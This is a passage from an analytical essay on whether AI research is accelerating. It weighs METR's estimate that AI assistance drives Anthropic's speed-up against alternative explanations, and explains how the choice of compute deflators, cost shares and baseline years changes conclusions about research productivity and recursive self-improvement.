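The size of the gain depends on how many points a given increase in compute adds. With the slope of 6.5 points per log unit that Cunningham and colleagues use, 8 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing 3.4x a year. But the physical compute of the largest training runs was growing 4–5x a year, so this slope would imply no algorithmic progress. If physical compute grew 5x and efficiency 3x, the slope was only about 3 points per log unit before April 2024 and 5.5 afterwards. Their threshold of 15% would become 34% with the earlier slope and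 18% with the later one.

METR also judged that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Whether that means Anthropic's research has become more productive depends on how a forecaster counts AI labour. Suppose people and experimental compute keep growing 3x a year, while growth in algorithmic efficiency rises from 3x to 9x. If people and compute are the only inputs counted, the return to research has doubled from 1 to 2. If AI agents raise growth in research effort to 6x, the return has risen only to 1.2, and if they raise it to 9x, the return has not changed. In the last case, the laboratory would have more labour, some of it from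 AI, but no better ideas per unit of effort. METR's 80% is evidence for that kind of explanation, but without a deflated series for AI labour, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the gain AI labour explains.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of posts, gave a different explanation in November 2026. In the 2024 speed-up, the pace of OpenAI's models roughly doubled, and since they were then the best available, the industry's frontier sped up with them. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. Each company has therefore sped up once. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should not be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later.

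This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers, since the earlier period would then already contain OpenAI's faster progress. METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its 80% figure deserves some weight. But two similar jumps at two companies, a year apart, are a good reason to doubt that most of the second jump came from AI assistance.

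dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data quite well. A larger model is an increase in input, so on this reading some of the speed-up is a one-time purchase of compute.

### Testing a claim about acceleration

A reader can test such claims by asking which deflator the author used, whose weights and which years, and then changing each in turn.

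Converting dollars with a constant price trend only restates the acceleration in spending. To correct for this, the reader can look up how prices changed in each of the two periods and subtract the difference from the acceleration in spending, with both measured in logs. When the price of compute falls 23% in one year and rises 35% in the next, the annual growth factor of spending has to be 1.75 times as large in the second year to keep compute growth constant.

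*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates the US stock of computing power by multiplying each year's investment by FLOP per second per dollar and subtracting depreciation. This stock doubled about every two years over several decades, while AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. Computing gets a weight of 0.20 among research inputs, because about 80% of research organisations' value added goes to staff. At that weight, the growth in computing implies a doubling of research output every ten years, which matches the papers and patents with no change in research productivity.

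A different weight would change the conclusion. Douglas and Verstyuk's figure of 0.45 for the whole US economy gives a doubling every 4.4 years from computing alone, and the example laboratory's 0.65 gives one every three years. Research would then appear to have become much less productive. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of AI test results supports the opposite conclusion, since it doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, far faster than a weight of 0.20 predicts. They suggest that AI's share of all computing was rising, whereas their main estimate holds it constant. An author who claims that research productivity has changed should therefore show the result using the cost shares of the laboratories in question, updated each year.

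A slow stretch just before the period of interest makes any speed-up look larger. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 eleven months later. Compared with those eleven months alone, the pace of 15 points a year after April 2024 would be almost 20 times faster, instead of the 1.9 times that Epoch AI found with data going back to 2021. However, Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and even its interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133. Using a baseline of several years and choosing start and end dates at the same point in the chip cycle both reduce the error from the choice of years.

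In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as evidence that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster does not depend on a deflator. It holds across changes in the years and models covered, although the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The extrapolation also requires the feedback from AI to research to be strong and growing, and that requirement is less robust. With a 9% gain per point, the loop falls short of the threshold under most of the deflators above but passes it under others. Counting labour as only a third of research effort cuts the 9% to about 3%.
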